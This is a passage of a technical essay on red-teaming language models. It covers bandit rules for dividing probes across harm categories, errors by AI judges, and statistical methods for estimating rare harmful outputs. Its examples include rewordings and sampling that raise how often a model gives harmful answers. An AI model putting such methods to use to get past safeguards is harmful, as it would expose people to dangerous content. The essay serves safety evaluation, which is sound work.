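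Bandit rules can disagree about which arms to try most, so a rule's allocation is not a reliable list of the model's weaknesses. Ziakas and colleagues propose using it as one, but their own two rules disagreed. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the upper-confidence-bound rule used one style for 35% of its attempts, while epsilon-greedy used that style for under 6% and another for 71%. When several arms have similar success rates, early luck can decide which one a rule favours. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury point out that few trials of one of their airline tasks mean only that the rule has not examined it closely, not that the task is safer.

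The hit rates in RedTWIZ are also higher than those in the categories that worry a red team most. A planner whose probes succeed more than 80% of the time gets useful feedback from almost every conversation. If hits were as rare as they are for hazardous biological help in the invented example, 200 conversations would most likely produce only misses.

The competition results do not show whether planning over categories helps. RedTWIZ scored 27.8% in the first tournament, with no planner, and 34.9% in the second, when it had a strategy planner but also three more strategies. It added the category planner for the third tournament, and its score fell to 12.3%. Horal and colleagues attribute a drop in part of that score to defenders becoming more resilient.

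### What the trials counted as cost

None of these trials assigned a cost to exposure, meaning harm to testers, legal risk, hazardous text or effects on live systems. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* limited the number of attempts and reported token use afterwards, while Maji and Ghose Chowdhury reported costs in dollars. With 50 trials, their best method found five times as many severity-weighted failures per dollar as an equal split. However, the dollar figure includes only the cost of simulating the customer, and no rule they tested used cost in making its choices.

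*AMT-X* (2026) also treats attack techniques as arms, but it measures its budget in conversation turns. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) compares bandit algorithms across 70 attacks and 15 open models, and leaves a separate cost for each arm to future work. No trial that assigns a cost to exposure had turned up by December 2026, though one may exist.

Token counts are a poor substitute for measuring people's exposure to harmful outputs, because they can fall while exposure rises. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* stopped testing each request at the first success, so a better scheduler used fewer tokens. Under LlamaGuard, Thompson sampling used 13% fewer attack tokens than the fixed ranking but produced harmful outputs for about 25 requests per 100 instead of 19. A team that has people check these outputs would have had about a third more to read.

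## What should count as a reward

Thompson sampling sends probes to whichever category seems likely to earn the most reward, so the choice of reward determines what a campaign finds. Most of the trials above rewarded successful attacks. A team can also reward severe failures, failures it has not seen before, or a more precise estimate of a hit rate. In the invented example, these rewards favour different categories even before the team accounts for the cost of each probe.

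### Hits and severity

If every hit earns 1, a probe earns θ on average. This favours A (false reassurance), followed by B (leaked personal data).

If a hit earns its severity weight, w, a probe earns wθ on average. This reverses the order, making D (hazardous biological help) worth 1.00 per probe and C (encouragement of self-harm) worth 0.50. The only change to the algorithm is to multiply each category's draw by its weight before comparing the draws.

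A large weight and a uniform prior can lead Thompson sampling to spend the whole budget on one behaviour. After 1,000 clean probes in D, the posterior for D is Beta(1, 1001), with a mean of about 0.001, so another probe there still has an expected value of about 2. Even if the team knew that a probe in C was worth exactly 0.50, the value sampled for D would be higher about 78% of the time. At 10 cost units each, the 1,000 probes would have used all 10,000 units, with a 61% chance of finding nothing.

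The weights are also matters of opinion. D leads C only while D's weight is above 1,000, and nobody can measure whether one case of hazardous biological help is 900 or 2,000 times as bad as one case of false reassurance. A team can at least check before the campaign whether plausible changes to the weights would change the order.

### Why repeated hits lose value

Both rewards give the hundredth hit the same value as the first. But once the developers know that the model reveals customers' home addresses, they learn little from ten more examples of the same leak. A few repeats are still useful, because they show that the first hit was not a mistake by the judge and give the developers cases for testing a fix.

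A simple compromise is to give the full weight to the first hit on a particular failure, half to the second, a quarter to the third, and so on. In the example, using the whole budget on C yields an expected 25 hits, worth 2,500 points at full weight. If all 25 were the same failure, halving would reduce the total to just under 200 points. Halving is only an illustration, and a team could choose a slower decline.

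### Failures not seen before

A stricter rule pays nothing for repeats. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, define the event of interest as

fail(output) × unseen(output, earlier failures),

where each factor is 0 or 1. They suggest three ways to decide whether a failure is new. The team can check whether its type on a fixed list has already come up, whether the repairs made so far would have prevented it, or whether it closely resembles an earlier failure. A coarse list will make a category look exhausted after a few hits, while a fussy measure of similarity will count each rewording of one leak as a discovery.

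Before the first probe, every failure is new, so A is again the best category. A's value falls as the team discovers its failures. The team therefore needs to estimate each category's missing mass, which is the probability that the next probe in that category will reveal a new failure.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of distinct failures seen exactly once, divided by the number of probes. If each probe reveals a particular failure with probability p, the chance that n probes all miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it turns up exactly once in n probes is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so its average contribution to the estimate is p(1 − p)^(n−1). These differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for any rare failure. Summing over all possible failures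 shows that the estimate is, on average, too high by at most 1/n. The team can compute the estimate without knowing how many failures exist or how likely each one is.

### Good-UCB

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, turned this estimate into a bandit rule. Their problem came from power grid security. Operators want to know which of perhaps 100,000 possible faults could bring down the system, but few are dangerous and they have only minutes to run simulations. Engineers can build several probability distributions that each give more weight to some of the dangerous faults. Each distribution is an arm, and a simulation earns a reward only if it finds a new dangerous fault.

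The rule, Good-UCB, tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest score,

U/n + b √(ln(4t) / n).

Here n is the number of draws from that arm, t is the total number of draws, and U is the number of dangerous items that the arm has produced once and that have not appeared anywhere else. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate. The second is a bonus for arms with few draws, whose size depends on a constant b.

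The table applies the rule to the equal split in the invented example. The hit counts are close to their expected values, but the counts of failures seen only once are invented.

| Category | Probes | Hits | Failures seen once | Good–Turing estimate | Score, b = 0.5 | Score, b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 250 | 3 | 0.0012 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| B | 2,500 | 50 | 20 | 0.0080 | 0.040 | 0.0093 |
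| C | 1,250 | 6 | 6 | 0.0048 | 0.050 | 0.0066 |
| D | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.0040 |

The estimate alone favours B. Category A has five times as many hits, but nearly all of them repeat a few failures the team already knows. Multiplying the estimates by the severity weights would favour C, at 0.48 against 0.08 for B. The estimate for D is zero, but it would also be zero if the team had already found every failure there many times over. The bonus is meant to deal with this ambiguity.

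How well it does so depends on b. Bubeck and colleagues used 0.5 in their main simulation and called it conservative. At that value the bonus in the table is far larger than any of the estimates, so the rule picks D because D has had the fewest probes. It would behave much like round-robin for a long time. With b = 0.02, the rule picks B. In a second simulation, where dangerous items were rarer, 0.02 worked better than 0.1, and they suggest reducing b when little missing mass remains. Their regret bound requires a b of about 4.2, which would be useless at these hit rates.

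Mistakes also matter less in this problem than in an ordinary bandit. If the rule draws too rarely from a good arm, it can still collect the undiscovered items later. Any reasonable rule eventually finds everything, so regret does not keep growing, and the advantage of a better rule is speed. The main simulation had seven arms, and the share of dangerous items halved from one arm to the next, from 51.2% to 0.8%. For very large sets of items, the formulas imply that Good-UCB needs half as many draws as an equal split to bring the undiscovered share in every arm down to 0.8%.

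These results assume that no dangerous item can come from two arms. Behaviour categories often overlap, however. For example, an agent that leaks a password has both exposed private data and misused a tool. When arms overlap, always choosing the one with the most missing mass can be suboptimal, even for a tester who knows every probability. Good-UCB still beat an equal split in a simulation with overlapping arms.

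Thompson sampling can use the same reward, but not with an ordinary Beta posterior. Early discoveries would keep the estimated rate high after the supply of new failures had run out. Camerlenghi, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Bayesian multi-armed bandits for single cell experiment design*, replaced the Beta distribution with a model of how many kinds of item remain unseen. They were choosing which tissues to take cells from in order to find new cell types. In the basic form of the model, if n cells have shown K types, the chance that the next cell is a new type is

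(c + σK) / (c + n),

where c is above zero and σ is between 0 and 1. This chance falls as n grows but never reaches zero, so the model avoids the Good–Turing estimate's problem with D. The full version also shares information between tissues. It found more cell types than earlier methods and came close to an oracle, on both simulated and real data. No trial of this method or of Good-UCB on behaviour categories had turned up by December 2026.

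### Less uncertainty about a rate

A team may want to know how often the model fails, and not just collect examples. The reward is then the drop in the variance of its estimate. For a category with posterior Beta(α, β) and mean p, one more probe is expected to reduce the variance by

p(1 − p) / (α + β + 1)².

This favours categories with hit rates near 0.5 and categories with few probes. If all four categories have had the same number of probes, A is the best choice. Over a long campaign, a team that always chooses the largest reduction gives A about 56% of the probes, B 26%, C 13% and D 4%. If the team wants to estimate severity-weighted harm instead, it has to multiply each variance by the square of the weight, which raises D's share to about 84%.

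Often the team only needs to know whether a rate is above some limit. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward designed for this kind of question. Each arm is a single prompt, and a pull sends that prompt to the model again and records whether the output shows a certain behaviour, such as refusing. Each prompt has its own rate θ, because a model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The aim is to estimate W, the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold ν.

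Let g be the probability, given the results so far, that a prompt's rate exceeds ν. The variance of W is the sum of g(1 − g) over all the prompts. A prompt adds most to it when g is 0.5, and nothing when the answer is certain. The expected reward for one more pull is

g(1 − g) − [θ g₁(1 − g₁) + (1 − θ) g₀(1 − g₀)],

where g₁ and g₀ are the values that g would take if the output did or did not show the behaviour. The formula needs a value for θ, which is unknown. A greedy version uses the posterior mean, while Thompson sampling uses a random draw from the posterior. Each then pulls the prompt with the highest expected reward.

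The first test estimated how many of 80 open-ended prompts from the MT-Bench benchmark would lead an AI judge to prefer GPT-4o-mini's answer to GPT-4.1-nano's more than 75% of the time. Each rule had 4,000 pulls, or 50 per prompt on average, and the researchers ran each one 1,000 times on stored outputs. Both adaptive rules reduced the variance faster than round-robin. Their estimates of W had settled after about 35 pulls per prompt, while round-robin's was still falling at 50. The greedy rule did slightly better than Thompson sampling, probably because the reward already favours uncertain prompts, so the extra exploration from random draws is unnecessary.

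The second test measured how many of 100 harmful requests GPT-4o-mini would refuse more than 95% of the time. The adaptive rules had no clear advantage. About 94 requests met that threshold, so most were alike, and confirming such a high refusal rate takes many pulls. With the study's prior, the chance that the true rate is below 95% is still about 30% after ten refusals in a row, and falls to about 2% after fifty. An adaptive rule saves pulls by no longer testing requests once their classification is clear, but only a handful became clear quickly.

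Longjohn and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When half of 100 prompts were clearly below the threshold, the adaptive rules soon stopped sampling them and beat round-robin. The choice of rule made no difference when all the prompts had the same rate.

A team could apply this reward to categories by asking which have hit rates above 1 in 1,000. After the equal split in the table above, the answer is practically certain for A, B and C. For D, with 250 clean probes and a uniform prior, g is about 0.78, so D accounts for nearly all the remaining variance and is the category to probe. But if every category were as rarely harmful as D, the team would have little to gain from choosing adaptively, as in the refusal test.

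### When the judge is wrong

All of these rewards depend on the judge's verdicts. If a judge flags a share s of harmful outputs and a share f of safe ones, the share of all outputs that it flags is

sθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose the judge catches every harmful output (s = 1) but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones (f = 0.01). The table shows what happens with 10,000 probes in each category.

| Category | True hits | False alarms | Flags that are real | True value per probe, with severity | Apparent value |
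|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90 | 92% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B | 200 | 98 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 50 | about 100 | 33% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| D | 5 | about 100 | 5% | 1.00 | 21 |

In D there are about 20 false alarms for every true hit. A rule that maximises severity-weighted hits would value D 14 times as highly as C, when D is actually worth twice as much. If a fifth category had the same weight as D and the model never failed in it, the category would still appear to be worth 20 per probe. The rule would spend most of its budget on the judge's mistakes in these two categories.

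False alarms also distort the other rewards. They tend to differ from one another, so a team that rewards new failures would count most of them as discoveries. The 250 probes in D would produce two or three false alarms, raising the Good–Turing estimate from zero to about 0.01, 20 times the true hit rate. A team that rewards certainty would become increasingly confident that D's hit rate is about 1 in 100.

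A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the human annotator marked 992 outputs as not harmful. A search for refusal phrases wrongly counted 27 of them (2.7%) as harmful, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 20 (2.0%). The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged only 6 (0.6%), but it missed 21 of the 48 harmful outputs. The measured rate of harm also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored outputs from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

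Judges do worse on the outputs that an adaptive method tends to collect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 outputs that one AI judge had flagged as harmful. On balanced samples of these, four other judges were little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the type of harm. These cases were harder than ordinary refusals because the first judge had already filtered out most of the obviously safe outputs. The filtering also distorted comparisons between attacks. In one comparison, an attack that generated many outputs and kept those a judge scored as most harmful had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

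The most direct remedy is for a person to confirm each flag in a rare, severe category before the team adds 1 to α. This means about 105 checks per 10,000 probes in D. A would need 1,090, but checking a sample is enough there. Asking a second AI judge is cheaper but less reliable. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, a 1% false-alarm rate would reduce the 100 false alarms in D to one. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. It recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first, which is another reason to give some reward for repeats.

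A team can also correct the rate arithmetically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978. If the judge flags a share F of all outputs, the corrected hit rate is

(F − f) / (s − f).

The team estimates s and f from a set of outputs that people have also labelled. For A, 1,000 labelled safe outputs are plenty, because they give f to within about 0.3 percentage points and A's hit rate is 10%. For D, the same error is six times the hit rate. Reducing the standard error from estimating f to half of D's hit rate would take about 160,000 labelled safe outputs, so the team cannot use the arithmetic in place of checking D's flags.

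To test whether a rate is below a limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of correcting the rate. A limit of L on the true rate becomes a limit of f + (s − f)L on the share of outputs flagged. With the judge in the example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1.10%. The judge flags 1.05% of D's outputs, so D passes by only 0.05 percentage points, and a small error in f would reverse the result.

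The team should estimate s and f separately for each category. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as s − f, where s and f are the rates at which the judge marks right and wrong exam answers as correct. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' results with a shared estimate can make the worse model look better with apparent confidence, as happened in one of the study's comparisons. Fiedler did not test categories of harm, but the risk is similar because a judge's errors also differ between categories, as they did for the classifier that had no category for misinformation.

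## Harmful outputs too rare to count

Nearly every probe in category D (hazardous biological help) is a miss, so even a judge that made no mistakes would give a team little information. At D's true hit rate of 0.0005, there is an 86% chance that 300 probes all miss. The team's Beta posterior then depends on its prior and the number of probes sent, and hardly at all on the model.

### What a clean record proves

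If a category's hit rate is θ, the chance that n independent probes all miss is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

θ_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 300 probes the bound is about 1%, which is 20 times D's true rate. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 1/302, nearly seven times the true rate. At a severity weight of 2,000, a probe in D would seem to be worth 6.6 points when it is worth 1.

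Lowering the bound to 0.0005 takes about 6,000 clean probes. At 10 cost units each, they would use six times the budget of the invented example. If the true rate were 0.0005, 6,000 probes would produce three hits on average, and the team would have only a 5% chance of seeing none.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean record should shift a team's beliefs towards the lower of two hit rates when one is twice the other. A record of 520 clean probes favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean probes when the higher rate is 1%, and about 46,000 when it is 0.01%.

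Probes written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent probes. The standard correction is to divide the number of probes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of probes per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 probes come from 12 templates and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 88 independent probes.

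When an expert bases each probe on the last result, the whole campaign counts as a single trial, but it can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary probes. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a failed campaign raises the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. If ordinary probes produced harmful outputs 0.1% of the time from the unsafe model and 0.05% of the time from the acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 probes with no harmful output to raise the odds as much. To claim this much evidence from a failed campaign, a team has to know how often its campaign succeeds against a model that has the dangerous ability, and almost no laboratory reports that figure.

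### Elicitation probability

A miss looks the same whether the input never produces harm or produces it once in a thousand tries. The two cases differ in the input's elicitation probability, p, the probability that any one sampled response to that input shows the behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 outputs per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

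Measuring a small p by counting takes thousands of outputs per input. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence in advance and computing the probability that the model would produce it. That takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same information. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead predicts a lower bound on the number of outputs it takes to get the first unsafe one. It predicts a bound because a team that samples ten outputs per prompt will almost never see an unsafe one if p is one in a million.

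Counting also gives no lower bound on p above zero until a harmful output is sampled. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtain such a bound by searching through possible outputs to a fixed input and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. This total cannot exceed p, so a poor search makes the bound looser but still valid.

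A category's hit rate is the average elicitation probability of the inputs that the team generates for it, and very different sets of inputs can have the same average. In category D, every input might produce a harmful output once in 2,000 tries, and sampling any one of them many times would then reveal the rate. Or one input in 2,000 might produce a harmful output every time while the others never do. A sample of 300 inputs would then contain none of the harmful ones 86% of the time, so even knowing each input's exact elicitation probability would be no better than counting hits. Elicitation probabilities are most useful when the risk is spread over many inputs.

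### Forecasting the worst inputs

The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues uses the elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

1. Convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many scores follows one of three distributions. The method assumes that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread.
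3. For high scores, the term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small. Since 1 − exp(−x) is close to x when x is small, S(ψ) is close to that term. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The tail of the original scores is also straight, even if the scores as a whole do not follow a Gumbel distribution.
4. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of m inputs, the i-th highest score gets the value S = i/(m + 1).
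5. Extend the line to the score that one input in n exceeds, where S = 1/n. This gives ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back gives p_n = exp(−e^(−ψ_n)).

Suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. Testing ten times as many inputs reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again. One input in 10,000 would then have a probability above 10^−2.67, or about 0.002, and one in 100,000 would have one above 10^−1.78, or about 0.017. A test that sampled one output from each of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly have found no harmful outputs.

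Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with inputs that asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. These forecasts were for the probability that the model would produce one chosen sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

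The forecast can fail badly when the test inputs do not include the kind that causes the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a weakness that one prompt in a hundred million triggers. A million-prompt test would most likely miss it, and the line would then be fitted only to ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

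### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model, called the proposal model, which produces the harmful behaviour more often. It then corrects for the difference. For a fixed input, let P(x) be the probability that the deployed model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k outputs from the proposal model, the estimate of the elicitation probability is

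(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

The ratio P/Q reduces the weight of outputs that the proposal model produces too often. In the invented example below, the deployed model has only two possible harmful outputs, X and Y.

| Output | P, deployed model | Q, proposal model | P/Q | Expected count in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00008 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 50 |
| Y | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 50 |
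| Anything harmless | 0.9999 | 0.80 | not needed | 400 |

With these counts, the estimate is (50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002)/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 11% of that value. Sampling the deployed model directly would take about 860,000 outputs to be as precise, and 500 outputs drawn that way would have only a 5% chance of containing a hit.

The method is less reliable if the proposal model rarely produces a harmful output that the deployed model can produce. Suppose a third harmful output, Z, has a probability of 0.0001 under both models. The true elicitation probability is now 0.0002. In 95% of runs, Z does not appear in the 500 samples, and the estimate stays near 0.0001. When Z does appear, it adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is then about ten times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many runs, but a team that runs the method once will get an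 estimate that is either too low or far too high.

Real gains are smaller than in the example with X and Y. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, which contain on average one harmful output when the probability is 0.0001, so the comparison is rough for the rarest behaviours.

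The method requires access to the deployed model's weights, because the researchers build the proposal model from them. The developer's red team can therefore use it, but a tester who can only send prompts cannot. The method also produces more harmful text that someone may have to handle. In the example, 500 samples from the proposal model contain about 100 harmful outputs, while 500 from the deployed model would probably contain none.

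A precise estimate for one input is weak evidence about its category. Angell and colleagues used another AI model to reword each of 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to get past the target model's safeguards. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most effective rewording.

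### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting treats a rare event as a series of more common ones. The team needs a severity score for outputs and a series of rising thresholds, L₁ to L_K, with the last one marking the failure. The probability of the failure is then

P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L_K, given L_(K−1)).

Four factors of about 0.15 multiply to about 0.0005. A few hundred outputs are enough to estimate each factor, but too few to estimate the product directly.

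Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method on models they could reach only by sending prompts. They counted an answer of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure because it wastes computing. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. They then generated variations of these, accepting only those whose answers were still above the current length threshold, until they had 1,000 prompts again. Then they raised the threshold and repeated the process.

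For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a tenth of the prompts at each stage passed its threshold, and 335 of the final 1,000 reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.0003. It took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would have produced about one output of 20,000 tokens. Eshra and colleagues also report results from as few as 200 evaluations, but only for models that failed on at least a tenth of the first prompts, so that the failures could simply be counted.

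These figures do not measure how often the models fail for ordinary users, because the prompts were random strings built from the vocabulary of a small language model. Using a different small model changed some estimates a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues found good agreement with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

Splitting works well for answer length because an answer can approach the limit gradually. Hazardous biological help may not have intermediate levels like this. If the model either refuses outright or gives full instructions, no threshold can separate a near miss from a safe refusal. A judge that scores partial help might provide those levels, but the study did not test this.

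Splitting can also be applied while the model is writing its answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause generation at intervals, copy the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. They weight each answer to keep the estimate correct on average. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the average estimate was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues. However, the harmful outputs in these tests were not very rare, with rates between 0.25% and 4%.

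The advantage over direct sampling was small when the event was rarer. For a story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 0.000012, the best version was only about twice as efficient, and the average error of a run with 14,336 samples was larger than the true rate itself. A version guided only by the toxicity score of the unfinished text did worse than direct sampling. A team can reuse the samples if it later widens its definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues did this, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 3% of the reference rate, while the estimates from two methods that relied on a proposal model were about 60% too low.

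How an estimate will be used determines whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 on very small models. Importance-sampling methods that searched over inputs often found no trigger and returned zero. A splitting method usually did best when errors in both directions counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted for much more. An estimate of zero would be especially damaging in D, because Thompson sampling would stop sending probes there.

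### Using the estimates to divide probes

Most of these methods estimate the elicitation probability of a single input, while Thompson sampling needs the hit rate of a category. The team can generate a sample of inputs in its usual way, estimate p for each and average the results. Because rewording changes p so much, rough estimates for many inputs are usually more useful than precise estimates for a few.

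Suppose the average for D is 0.0005, uncertain by about a factor of three either way. The team can replace D's Beta posterior with a normal distribution for ln θ, centred on ln 0.0005 with a standard deviation of ln 3. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, except that the team must update D's distribution numerically after each ordinary probe of D.

| Belief about D | Middle 95% of draws, in severity points per probe | Chance that D's draw beats C's true value of 0.50 |
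|---|---|---|
| Beta posterior after 300 clean probes | 0.17 to 24 | 93% |
| Estimate of 0.0005, within a factor of three | 0.12 to 8.6 | 74% |

The estimate removes many of the very high draws that would otherwise keep sending probes to D. It would also help with the opposite problem, where a team starts with a prior so low that D is never chosen. No trial of this substitution across behaviour categories had been found by December 2026.

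In the closest test, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to divide a computing budget between two input generators, aiming to find the input with the highest elicitation probability. The generators were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better but was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per input. The researchers took 100 to 1,000 inputs from each, forecast the highest probability each would reach with the remaining budget, and chose the generator with the higher forecast.

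The forecast picked the right generator in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the generator that was more often the right choice. When the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time, so most of its mistakes probably made little difference. The method also tends to overestimate more as it extrapolates further. This may favour the cheaper generator, because the same money buys more of its inputs and so its forecast has to extrapolate further.

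### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between estimating how likely rare events are and exploring what they look like. A red team may need to do both. Developers need examples of a model's failures in order to repair it, and they need to know how often users will encounter the problem to decide whether the repair is urgent.

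A search designed to produce failures does not measure how often they occur. As Jones and colleagues point out, it can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs. A single confirmed failure still proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, a possibility that no estimate based on clean probes can rule out. In a category as severe as D, that proof may justify a repair even if the rate is unknown.

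Adding the results of such a search to α and β would distort the allocation. Suppose a team runs 300 probes in D without a hit, then asks an expert, who gets one hit in 40 attempts. If the team pools all 340 results, the posterior mean is 2/342, or about 0.006, nearly 12 times the true rate for its ordinary probes. The expert's hit belongs in the list of failures to fix, and should change α only if the team treats expert attempts as a separate arm.

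## How much to explore in each category

Thompson sampling already explores uncertain categories more than well-known ones, because draws from their wider posteriors vary more. But a posterior's width depends only on the prior and the hits and misses so far. It does not take into account that the probes all came from one template, that the budget is about to run out, or that the team plans to publish a hit rate afterwards, so a team may want to adjust exploration category by category.

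### Widening the posterior

One adjustment is to divide α and β by a constant, γ, and draw from Beta(α/γ, β/γ). The team's record of hits and misses stays as it was. A γ above 1 widens the distribution, and a γ below 1 narrows it. Chapelle and Li tried this in simulations, using the same constant for every arm. The mean does not change, and the variance grows by a factor of about γ. (Chapelle and Li give the factor as the square of the constant, which is a slip.)

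A category with one hit in 98 probes has the posterior Beta(2, 98), whose mean is 0.02. With γ = 4, the posterior becomes Beta(0.5, 24.5), which has the same mean. The standard deviation roughly doubles, from 0.014 to 0.027, but the median draw falls from 0.017 to 0.009. This is because a hit rate can't go below zero, so the wider posterior balances a few very high draws with many more near zero.

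Suppose this is the posterior for category B (leaked personal data), and the team already knows the rates of A (false reassurance) and C (encouragement of self-harm). With severity weights, B's draw must exceed 0.01 to beat A and 0.05 to beat C. If all hits count equally, it must exceed 0.10 to beat A.

| B's draw must exceed | In order to beat | Chance with γ = 1 | Chance with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
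| 0.01 | A, with severity weights | 73.9% | 48.5% |
| 0.05 | C, with severity weights | 3.9% | 11.5% |
| 0.10 | A, on raw hits | 0.04% | 2.4% |

Widening helps B when its rival is well ahead and hurts B when the rival is behind. The effect reverses at a hit rate of about 0.027.

Widening the posterior for D (hazardous biological help) in order to test it more can lead to testing it less. After 300 clean probes and with severity weights, D's draw beats C's true value 93% of the time, but only 59% of the time with γ = 4. On raw hits, widening does raise D's chance of beating A, but only to about 1 in 50,000.

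Chapelle and Li also tested an optimistic variant, which replaces any draw below the posterior mean with the mean. Combined with γ = 4, this would let B beat A every time in the first row of the table and leave the other two rows unchanged. In their simulation, which used ten arms and no widening, the variant gave only a marginal gain. They suggest this is because, with many arms, the winning draw is usually above its mean anyway.

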